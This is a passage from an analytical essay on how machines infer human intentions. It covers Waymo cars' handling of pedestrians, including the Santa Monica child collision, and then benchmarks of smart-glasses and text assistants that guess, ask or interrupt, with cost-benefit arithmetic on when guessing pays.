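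According to Waymo, ReD can also represent a competent driver who anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict. This makes it the more useful benchmark for intention reading, because a test that starts when the pedestrian is already in the road mostly measures reactions. Waymo developed both benchmarks for evaluating its own cars, but it has released ReD's research code for non-commercial use, so outsiders can check the model.

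### Reading people or braking in time

Waymo's cars drive more than 4 million miles a week, much of it in dense city traffic, without crawling past every person on the pavement. This is one reason to think they infer intentions well, since a car that couldn't tell who was about to cross would have to slow down for everyone. The large reduction in intersection crashes also fits, since intersections are where drivers most need to predict what others will do.

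But the cars have done about as well when there was no one whose intentions they had to infer. Single-vehicle injury crashes fell by 97%, slightly more than those with pedestrians. A driver that never drinks, never looks at a phone and sees in every direction at once will hit fewer lamp posts and fewer pedestrians, without any special insight into what pedestrians intend.

Fast reactions also reduce the need to predict what a pedestrian will do. Suppose a woman steps out 15 metres in front of a car doing 40 km/h that can brake at 8 metres per second squared. Braking takes 7.7 metres. A driver who needs 1.2 seconds to react travels 13.3 metres before braking, so he needs 21 metres in all and hits her unless he had already slowed. A system that reacts in 0.2 seconds needs about 10 metres and stops in time.

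The rule for acting on a guess set the threshold for slowing at 5% because slowing in time gained 20 seconds. If quick braking means that slowing early gains only 2 seconds, the threshold rises to one in three, and the car can keep its speed past most of the people a human driver has to worry about. This works only when the pedestrian is far enough away. If she steps out 8 metres ahead, neither a human driver nor the system can stop in time, and only a car that had already slowed will miss her.

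Injury records alone are not enough to judge how well Waymo's cars predict who will cross, because they reflect failures to anticipate a crossing but not unnecessary braking. A car that predicted crossings perfectly and one that braked for everyone within three metres of the kerb might both injure nobody, though the second would frustrate its passengers with needless stops. Telling them apart would require data on how often a car slows for people who were not going to cross.

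Waymo's figure for front-to-rear crashes is about half the human one, a much smaller reduction than in its other crash figures. That is what one would expect if the cars sometimes stop when the driver behind doesn't see why, but the figure doesn't show which vehicle was in front. The record is strong evidence that Waymo's mix of prediction, caution and quick braking protects pedestrians, but weak evidence about how much of the protection comes from prediction. I would guess that prediction accounts for the smaller part.

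### A child between two cars in Santa Monica

Individual incidents can show more than totals about how well Waymo's cars infer what pedestrians intend. On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 in the morning, an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents, described the crash in a preliminary report in March, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). Five cars were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the right rear door of the last one, walked to its front and crossed quickly between it and the Chevrolet Suburban ahead. The Waymo, coming the other way at 17 mph, braked but hit her with its front right corner. She fell, then walked to the kerb, and reported minor injuries.

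NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened a separate federal investigation, describes the girl as running from behind a double-parked SUV, but in the NTSB's account, which draws on video, the SUV was standing in the queue. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that this was the second time a Waymo had made contact with a child, according to federal records.

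Waymo defended the car's performance in a statement quoted by Education Week (2026), saying that its system detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 before contact. It added that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph (Insurance Journal, *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School*, 2026). The NTSB confirms the 17 mph and the braking but gives no speed at impact.

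If these figures are right, the car reacted very well. Braking distance is proportional to the difference between the squares of the starting and final speeds, which is 253 for slowing from 17 to 6 mph (289 − 36) and 93 for slowing from 17 to 14 mph. The modelled human therefore had a little over a third of the car's braking distance. With hard braking, that corresponds to reacting about a quarter of a second later.

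The car's choice of speed looks less good by the same arithmetic. Stopping completely from 15 mph gives 225, which is less than 253, so if the car had been going 15 mph and had braked at the same spot and equally hard, it would have stopped before it reached her. The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier.

Comparing the car with a human in the same situation assumes that the human would also have been driving at 17 mph. The girl got out on the far side of a car in a queue, so her posture and gaze probably would not have helped any driver. But a driver could see a school at drop-off time, with other children nearby, a crossing guard and a line of cars with parents in them. NHTSA is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" in these circumstances.

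Slowing from 17 to 15 mph over 100 metres adds 1.8 seconds to a trip. Even if hitting a child counts as only as bad as losing one day of somebody's time, which is absurdly low, slowing is worthwhile when the chance of a child running out is above about 1 in 50,000. The trained crossing predictors don't estimate this chance for a street as a whole, because they estimate a probability only for pedestrians they can already see.

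### Errors that injure nobody

The injury figures include the Santa Monica crash but omit many mistakes about what other people mean. Waymo's cars have repeatedly driven past stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin while the buses' red lights were flashing and their stop arms were out. These signals are about as explicit as any in traffic, and the law defines their meaning. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, Waymo issued a software recall in December 2025, and in November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether it had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after the date by which Waymo said the fix was fully in place. Waymo reported no collisions.

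In another incident, the car may have done nothing wrong. On 28 August 2026, a two-year-old girl fell in a San Francisco crosswalk while walking with her father, Ben Fisher. *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler* (Maxwell, 2026) retells the San Francisco Chronicle's report. Fisher said that a Waymo at the stop sign began to move into the intersection just as his daughter stumbled, so he rushed between them with her stroller, and the car stopped about 13 feet away. "I think my child could have very easily been killed," he said. Waymo replied that its sensors had detected both father and daughter and that the car had stopped before he pushed the stroller in front of it.

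Maxwell cites no police finding or video, so the order of events remains in dispute. The two accounts agree that the car detected the pedestrians and stopped short of them. Fisher saw it display a signal that it was yielding to pedestrians, but he didn't wait to see whether it would. This fits the street studies, in which pedestrians said they relied on a vehicle's speed and distance. If the car was rolling forward, as he says, its movement contradicted its display. Either way, Fisher could not tell what the car would do. Waymo said it is still working on how its cars communicate their movements.

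In December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco. Waymo cars stalled at intersections and added to the jams until the company paused its service. Waymo later said that its cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop but sometimes send remote staff a request to check the software's interpretation of the situation, and that the blackout produced more requests than the staff could answer quickly.

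Stopping may have been the right choice for one car that was unsure about one light, but it was a bad choice for hundreds of cars at once because each stop delayed everyone behind. The stalls are weaker evidence about intention reading than they seem, since the cars were trying to determine the state of the intersection, not what another driver would do. But a blackout turns many intersections into four-way stops, where drivers have to work out who goes first from each other's movements.

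### When self-driving cars misjudge whose turn it is

*The Halting Problem* (2023), by Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen, analyses 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos that enthusiasts filmed while riding in self-driving cars. According to the University of Copenhagen's summary, *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023), the main problem the team found was that the cars had trouble working out when to give way and when others were giving way to them. Brown, a professor of human–computer interaction, wrote in The Conversation that the cars' most common response to an unusual situation was to stop.

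The study can't show how often this happens, because people upload the rides they find interesting and the footage covers several companies' cars at an earlier stage of development. It does show in detail how an encounter goes wrong, which crash statistics can't.

The problem persists, according to Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026). Brown has since filmed self-driving cars in the United States, where many intersections are four-way stops and the order of arrival decides who goes first. The cars stop and take a very long time to decide. Sometimes they then set off at the same moment as another car and stop again. Both the hesitation and the second stop confuse human drivers, who watch for a car to roll forward slightly or ease off and respond at once. A car that takes longer to decide may set off for a gap that someone else has already taken.

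In the same article, Hannah Pelikan, who has filmed self-driving shuttle buses for the project, argues that stopping is not always the safe option, because a machine that shows uncertainty by stopping can create new problems.

The Copenhagen summary describes a family of four standing at the kerb of a residential street with no pedestrian crossing. A driverless car approached and slowed, and the two adults waved it on. It stopped beside them anyway and stayed there for 11 seconds. When the family gave up waiting and began to cross, the car started moving, and they jumped back onto the pavement. The passenger in the back rolled down the window and shouted, "Sorry, self-driving car!"

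The car's first mistake, waiting after the family had waved it on, did little harm, and a car that can't read a wave reliably is right to wait. But after it had stood still for several seconds, the family reasonably concluded that it was giving way and changed their plan. The 11 seconds they had spent standing at the kerb were then poor evidence that they would stay there. Either driving on at the wave or waiting until all four had crossed would have worked.

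## Assistants that guess what their user wants

A car near a pedestrian mostly has to predict whether and when she will step in front of it. An assistant in her smart glasses has to infer what she wants from more possibilities than anyone could list. She may want the pharmacy's opening hours, a reminder to call her doctor, some music, or to be left alone. But the assistant can ask her, which a car can hardly do, and it may also have her calendar and a record of what she wanted last week.

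### Acting out a wish in front of a camera

Researchers at Meta, which sells smart glasses, have built a test of this kind of guessing called WAGIBench. In *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents*, Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues (2025) describe writing 165 short scripts around popular phone apps and everyday places. They had 348 people act these out while wearing glasses that recorded video and sound. In one script, the person puts something in the recycling bin and has a different kind of object ready. The script's goal is a web search for whether the second object is recyclable. Participants chose the objects themselves and repeated their scripts on different days. The team kept 3,477 recordings, averaging 30 seconds.

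A model gets four kinds of information about each recording:

- the video
- a transcript of the speech, because none of the models could process sound directly
- the contents of seven phone apps, such as the calendar and messages, which a language model invented to protect the participants' privacy
- written summaries of up to five earlier recordings of the same person, with what the person wanted each time

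Much of this information is not useful. The phone provides a useful clue in about a quarter of the recordings, and the person's habits provide one in about 15%.

In the multiple-choice version of the test, the model picks the wearer's goal from four options. The three wrong options are goals from other recordings, either similar to the right answer or unrelated. In the open version, the model writes the goal itself, and a second language model grades it against the script. A very relevant goal gets 1, a borderline one 0.5 and an irrelevant one 0.

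| Model | Multiple choice | Average grade for its own proposals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 88% | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion parameters | 88% | 0.50 |
| InternVL2.5, 78 billion | 87% | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 78% | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion | 72% | 0.25 |
| InternVL2.5, 2 billion | 44% | 0.21 |

The bottom rows matter for a product because only small models run efficiently on the glasses themselves. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones now exist.

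Eleven people who had never seen the recordings took the multiple-choice test on some of them. They got 97% right when the wrong options were unrelated and 93% when they were similar. The best model in that comparison got 91% and 84%.

Some of the models' mistakes came from missing relevant details. In one recording, a person crosses items off a list until only "file taxes" is left. All the human viewers picked the search for how to file taxes, but only a quarter of the models did. In another, the wearer wanted to look up how to apply to a university, and their phone's calendar listed the application deadline. A Christmas tree was in the background. Given only the video, the model suggested searching for decorating ideas, and it gave the same answer after the researchers added the deadline but no other data from the phone.

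### What 93%, 84% and 55% measure

Veerabadran and colleagues write that the best model, GPT-4.1, produces relevant goals 55% of the time, but 55% is its average grade, with borderline goals counted as half. It would get the same average if 55% of its goals were very relevant and the rest useless, or if 10% were very relevant and 90% borderline.

The scripts supply a ground truth that none of the traffic studies had, because the researchers told each person which goal to act out. But the people recorded did not need to have that goal. Someone following a script shows the cues it requires, whereas someone who has really run out of rice may throw the box away while thinking about work. The team also cut everything off-script, which reduced 155 hours of acceptable footage to 29. Glasses worn all day would have to pick out the relevant moments themselves. For both reasons, the models would probably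 do worse on unscripted life.

A good guess can also be marked wrong because it doesn't match the script. One participant was drawing a vase that was hard to recognise, and the scripted goal was to search for pictures of vases and flowers. All the human viewers chose drawing tutorials instead and scored zero. The open version of the test is fairer here, because the grader can accept a sensible goal that differs from the script.

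The 93% score for people comes from only 586 of the recordings, or 17%. The team chose recordings where three annotators had agreed almost perfectly on which object was involved and which stretch of video mattered. They also left out every recording that depended on phone data or past habits, because people found that material hard to read through. People would presumably score lower on recordings that were less clear or needed more than sight and sound.

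Selecting the recordings does not seem to have made the test easier for the models. The best model's two scores on the selected recordings average 87.5%, and the best Qwen model got 87.6% on the whole collection. If the Qwen figure also averages the two kinds of question, as it appears to, the selected recordings were about as hard for the model as the rest. The nine-point gap between people and the model is then fair for clear recordings, but the gap on unclear ones is unknown.

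Neither figure is comparable to the 55%. Random answers would get 25% in the multiple-choice test, and the options make it easier by reducing everything the wearer might want to four things. Nobody asked people to propose goals themselves, so there is no human score for that harder task. Such a score would be below 100%, since two people who watched the same recording and compared two proposed goals agreed on which was better, or that neither was, only 75% of the time.

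### Acting on a 55% guess

The earlier rule for acting on a guess is equivalent to C < B × p / (1 − p), where the loss from a wrong action (C) must be smaller than the gain from a right one (B) times the odds that the guess is right. At p = 55%, the odds are 0.55 / 0.45, so unasked help is worthwhile only if the loss from a wrong action is less than about 1.2 times the gain from a right one.

Showing a search result on the inside of the lens is easily justified, because it might save the wearer ten seconds if it is the right search and take only two seconds to ignore if it isn't. Reading the same result aloud in the middle of a conversation might take 30 seconds to explain, three times as long as it would save, so the glasses should not do it. Ordering the rice might save a minute but take ten minutes to undo.

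The limit is stricter if borderline goals are no use to the wearer. Suppose 40% of the proposals are very relevant and 30% are borderline, which also averages 0.55. The harm from a mistake then has to stay below two thirds of the gain from a useful proposal.

The 55% is an average over a collection of recordings, so the chance that a particular guess is right, which the reasoning above takes to be 55%, can be much higher or lower. For example, an assistant might be right 90% of the time in the half of cases where the signs are clear and 20% of the time in the other half, which averages to 55%. If an action gains 10 seconds when the guess is right and loses 30 when it is wrong, an assistant that always acts loses 8 seconds per case on average. One that can tell which cases are clear, and acts only on those, gains an average of 6 seconds each time it acts.

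An assistant with a mediocre average score can still be useful if it can tell its good guesses from its bad ones. That requires calibrated probabilities, and WAGIBench's scores don't measure calibration.

The average also depends on the mix of cases. About two thirds of the goals in WAGIBench are searches, and every recording contains a goal, because Veerabadran and colleagues assume that the user starts every interaction. An assistant that speaks unasked also has to judge when the user wants help. Suppose a wearer wants help in one half-minute out of 20, and the glasses make an offer in every one. Then only about 2.75% of the offers would be right, and they would do more good than harm only if the harm from a wrong offer were less than a thirty-fifth of the benefit from a right one.

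### When to step in

*Vinci2* (2026) counts an unrequested intervention as correct only if it comes at about the right moment, offers the right kind of help and has relevant content. A system that met each requirement 80% of the time, independently, would meet all three about half the time.

Most models have trouble with the first requirement. *EgoPro-Bench* (Ran, Ou and colleagues, 2026) gave models a first-person video as it unfolded, along with a description of the camera wearer and their past preferences. At each point, the model either stayed silent or offered help. The figures below are for the 2,000 videos in which the help depended on what the wearer might want, in settings such as shopping, cooking and travel. An offer counts as right if it came at a suitable time.

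| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Ten open models, not trained for the task | 7% to 15% | 73% to 100% |
| Model trained on similar videos | 72% | 50% |
| The same, trained to reason briefly first | 67% | 58% |

The untrained models rarely missed a chance to help because they spoke almost constantly. One of them had a recall of 100% and a precision of 9%. The trained model started out as one of the better untrained ones. Taking the averages at face value, before training it spoke about 500 times for every 100 moments that called for help, and about 77 of those interventions were well timed. After training it spoke about 69 times, and 50 were well timed. The untrained version is more helpful overall only if a needless interruption does less than about a fifteenth as much harm as a timely one does good.

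The 72% measures how well the trained model timed its help. What it then said scored about 3 on a five-point scale for usefulness. Language models invented the wearers, including their personalities and memories, chose when they would want help, and filtered the results, so the 72% partly measures how well the trained model agrees with other models.

*Pro²Assist* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps people through tasks with fixed steps, such as making tea or putting up a tent. It uses a camera and motion sensors in the wearer's glasses, along with a written guide to the task. Because the goal is given, the system doesn't have to infer it, which makes the problem more manageable. It has to recognise which step the wearer is on and whether they are starting it, in the middle of it or about to finish. Head movement helps, because people move their heads a lot when looking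 for the next object and hold them still while pouring.

On moments taken from existing video collections, the system identified the step 94% of the time and the stage within the step 77% of the time. It was right about whether to speak 86.9% of the time, with misses and false alarms each below 8%. Misses and false alarms must make up the remaining 13.1%, so their rates are probably shares of all moments. In that case, the system would have missed more than 8% of the needed interventions.

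Xu and colleagues also had 20 people wear the glasses while making tea or preparing simple food. Afterwards the participants watched their own recordings and marked when help would have been welcome. This is the method that researchers considered infeasible for pedestrians on a street, and it makes these labels some of the best evidence of intention in the field. The system's score for timing in this test is

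e^(−(t − s) / (e₁ − s)),

where s and e₁ are the start and end of the period in which help is welcome and t is the moment it arrives. Help at the start scores 1, help halfway through scores 0.61 and help at the last moment scores 0.37. Help outside the period, or for the wrong step, scores 0. The system scored up to 2.29 times as high as the others in the test. Without a check that stopped it from repeating advice until something had changed, people found it about twice as intrusive. Eighteen of the 20 called it useful, though they were volunteers doing short tasks with the researchers' own glasses.

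In *EgoVoice* (2026), a test of spoken help during physical tasks, closed commercial voice systems had the opposite fault from Ran and colleagues' untrained models. They responded only when the user spoke, and people assembling something mostly work in silence, so none had an F1 above 0.03. An open model that can choose to speak reached 0.11, largely by describing what the person was doing.

Scoring has to penalize both needless interruptions and silence when an interruption is called for. In one competition, described in *Ambient @ EgoProactive 2026* (2026), models choose about every eight seconds whether to interrupt or stay silent, and the F1 scores for the two choices are averaged. If half the moments call for an interruption, a model that always interrupts gets 0.67 for interrupting and 0 for staying silent, an average of 0.33. The entrants picked their own model by the geometric mean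 of the two scores (the square root of their product), which is zero for a model that always interrupts. *EgoArgus* (2026) also includes cases where the correct response is to say nothing.

### Travellers who hint

A text assistant has an easier time in one way, because the user has already said something. But people often start with a vague request, add to it as they go and hint at what they want.

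*UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to simulate travellers who needed flights, hotels, cars or restaurants. At the start, the agent learns only the basic plan. Each traveller has several preferences and hints at one when the agent asks about the right topic, or occasionally when the conversation makes no progress. For example, someone who wants a direct flight might mention having a packed schedule and disliking time in transit.

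For each part of the trip, the agent chooses from a list of four options that meet all the preferences (one of them the cheapest), ten that break at least one, and five that are irrelevant. The table shows how often three of the eleven models chose an option that met every preference, and what share of the preferences they learned by asking.

| Model | One choice allowed: met all preferences | Found by asking | Several choices allowed: met all preferences | Found by asking |
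|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36% | 24% | 73% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33% | 24% | 69% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 32% | 26% | 62% | 31% |

When they had one choice, the eleven models succeeded about a fifth of the time on average. Picking from the list at random would succeed 21% of the time, because 4 of the 19 options are acceptable. The comparison is slightly unfair to the models, which had to search correctly before they saw the list, but the weaker ones show little sign of having understood the traveller.

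When the models could name several options, GPT-4o's success rate doubled even though it learned roughly half as many of the traveller's preferences, so it improved by covering more possibilities. Claude Sonnet 4 learned the most preferences but did not make the best choices, so learning a preference and using it are separate skills. Longer conversations did not reliably help. Qian and colleagues conclude that many models guess early, and they rarely saw one ask too many questions.

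Guessing early also assumes that the user already has a preference. *AcCoRD* (2026), a later benchmark of the same kind, includes preferences that form only when the agent brings up some piece of information. A traveller may have no view about airports until she learns that the cheap flight lands two hours from the city, so an assistant could not infer her preference before then, however well it read her hints. Similarly, the driver in the main lane may not have decided whether to yield until the other car draws level.

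### Asking or guessing

Newer and much stronger models still tend to guess. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), agents operate a computer for simulated users of different kinds, who leave some of their requirements unsaid. On information-finding tasks, which had most of the omissions, only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked a question in more than 5% of runs. Of the 609 questions the models asked, only 24% were about something the user had left out. Another 53% were about requirements the user had already stated, and the rest were unrelated to any requirement.

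*iPrefBench* (2026) tested agents that operate a phone and found that they often failed to notice when they needed to ask the user a question. Poor wording was not the cause, since the 46 questions Claude Opus 5 asked averaged nearly 99 out of 100 for being specific, answerable and offering options where possible.

The usual scoring hides this because it gives a lucky guess as much credit as an informed one. *EgoUseBench* (2026) gave agents first-person video and a request that could refer to more than one item on a website. Four models, among them versions of Gemini and DeepSeek, chose the right item in 78 of 112 runs, or 70%. When the researchers read through those 78 runs, they found that in 69 the agent had chosen while at least two items still fitted the request. The agent had first received an answer that settled which item the user meant in only 3.

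The agents guessed better than chance. Even if all 34 failures were also unresolved guesses, the agents guessed right in 69 of 103 cases, or 67%. At that rate, guessing is the right policy when a mistake does less than twice as much harm as a success does good, but it is a bad policy when the agent is spending the user's money.

Some models ask too much instead. In *LHAW* (2026), a set of long tasks with details missing, a language model graded the questions that other models asked. It judged that GPT-5.2 asked needless questions in 38% of the runs in which it asked anything, and that the Gemini models asked too little in 31% of theirs. Earlier studies reviewed in *AgentAbstain* (2026) mostly found that models asked too little. In one, ten language models became less inclined to ask as the conversation went on, and in another, agents made up missing details instead of asking for them.

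### What a question is worth

The rule for acting on a guess extends to asking. Suppose a question costs the user an amount a and the answer settles what they want. Asking then brings B − a, while acting on the guess brings p × B − (1 − p) × C on average. Asking is better than acting when

a < (1 − p) × (B + C),

and better than doing nothing when a is less than B.

For the glasses that are right 55% of the time, showing a search result saved 10 seconds if the guess was right and lost 2 if it was wrong. Asking first is worthwhile only if it takes less than 0.45 × 12, or 5.4 seconds. A spoken question and answer take about that long, so the glasses may as well show the result. Ordering the rice saved a minute if the guess was right and lost ten minutes if it was wrong. Asking is better than ordering without asking if it takes less than 297 seconds, and better than doing nothing if it takes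 less than 60, so the glasses should ask.

This assumes that the user's answer settles the matter, which it may not in practice. In *PersonaCUABench*, 9% of the simulated users' answers conflicted with the task those users had been given, and runs with such an answer scored 0.14, against 0.29 for the others. Across runs of the same task, asking a question was associated with better results than not asking for four models and worse results for five. Real users would presumably contradict themselves less than a language model playing a role, but they can also get tired of answering. *Asking What Matters* (2026), on programming tasks, likewise finds that extra questions waste the user's effort without improving the result, partly because they fill the agent's context with irrelevant answers.

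Researchers can train models to make this choice better. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) reports that models given only instructions either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to help. Li, Wu and Meng therefore trained a model with two rewards. The first depends on how much the user's reply raises the probability that a second, fixed model assigns to the correct answer. If the reply raises it from 20% to 80%, the reward is the logarithm of 4, about 1.4. A reply that doesn't change the probability earns no reward. The second reward is positive or negative depending on whether the request was ambiguous, so the model learns when to ask as well as how.

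*CLEAT* (2026) reports on another such method. The trained agent asked a question about 85.6% of the vague requests in a standard set, and it chose correctly between asking and answering 84% of the time on vague and complete requests together. The habit of guessing therefore seems to come largely from how developers train the models, and they could change it.

### Wrong guesses that look fine

When a car wrongly guesses what a pedestrian will do, the error usually shows within seconds, because the pedestrian steps out unexpectedly or the car stops when nobody is crossing. A text assistant that wrongly guesses what its user wants may still give an answer that looks good, so the user may not notice the error.

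Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied this in agents that search the web at length and write a report with citations. They collected two weeks of conversations from three junior researchers who used such an agent. In 176 of the 203 cases where a researcher rephrased a question after seeing the answer, the new version added information. Most often this was the scope, such as the place or period, followed by the exact technical term and preferences about the answer. The team then removed these kinds of detail from questions in three existing tests, for example by replacing "NSAIDs" with "pain relievers", and gave both versions to three agents, one of which used GPT-5.4.

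The answers to the incomplete questions met the original need less well, especially when the scope was missing or a term was vague. The citations still supported the claims as well as before, but the agents had written sound reports on a slightly different question. Most often they showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing, and when they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. Those reports lost more quality than the others in three conditions out of four, perhaps because the agents noticed only the most serious gaps. With incomplete questions, more of the agents' search terms appeared in neither the question nor the documents found so far, so the agents were probably filling the gaps with what was typical in their training.

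A junior researcher may ask for a report because they don't know the subject well, and so may not see that it answers the wrong question. In *From Seeing to Acting*, a survey of smart glasses, Zhang, Chen and Liu (2026) point out that a user can retry after a wrong answer, but when glasses act, a false memory or an unauthorised purchase may do harm long afterwards. If the glasses wrongly record that the woman has taken her medicine, she may skip a dose before anyone notices.

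Unnoticed mistakes also inflate the estimate of p. Suppose an assistant is right 55% of the time and its users notice a third of its mistakes. A developer who counts complaints would see 15% failures and estimate p at 85%. The rule would then justify acting unasked whenever the harm of a mistake is less than 5.7 times the benefit of a success, when the correct limit is 1.2 times.
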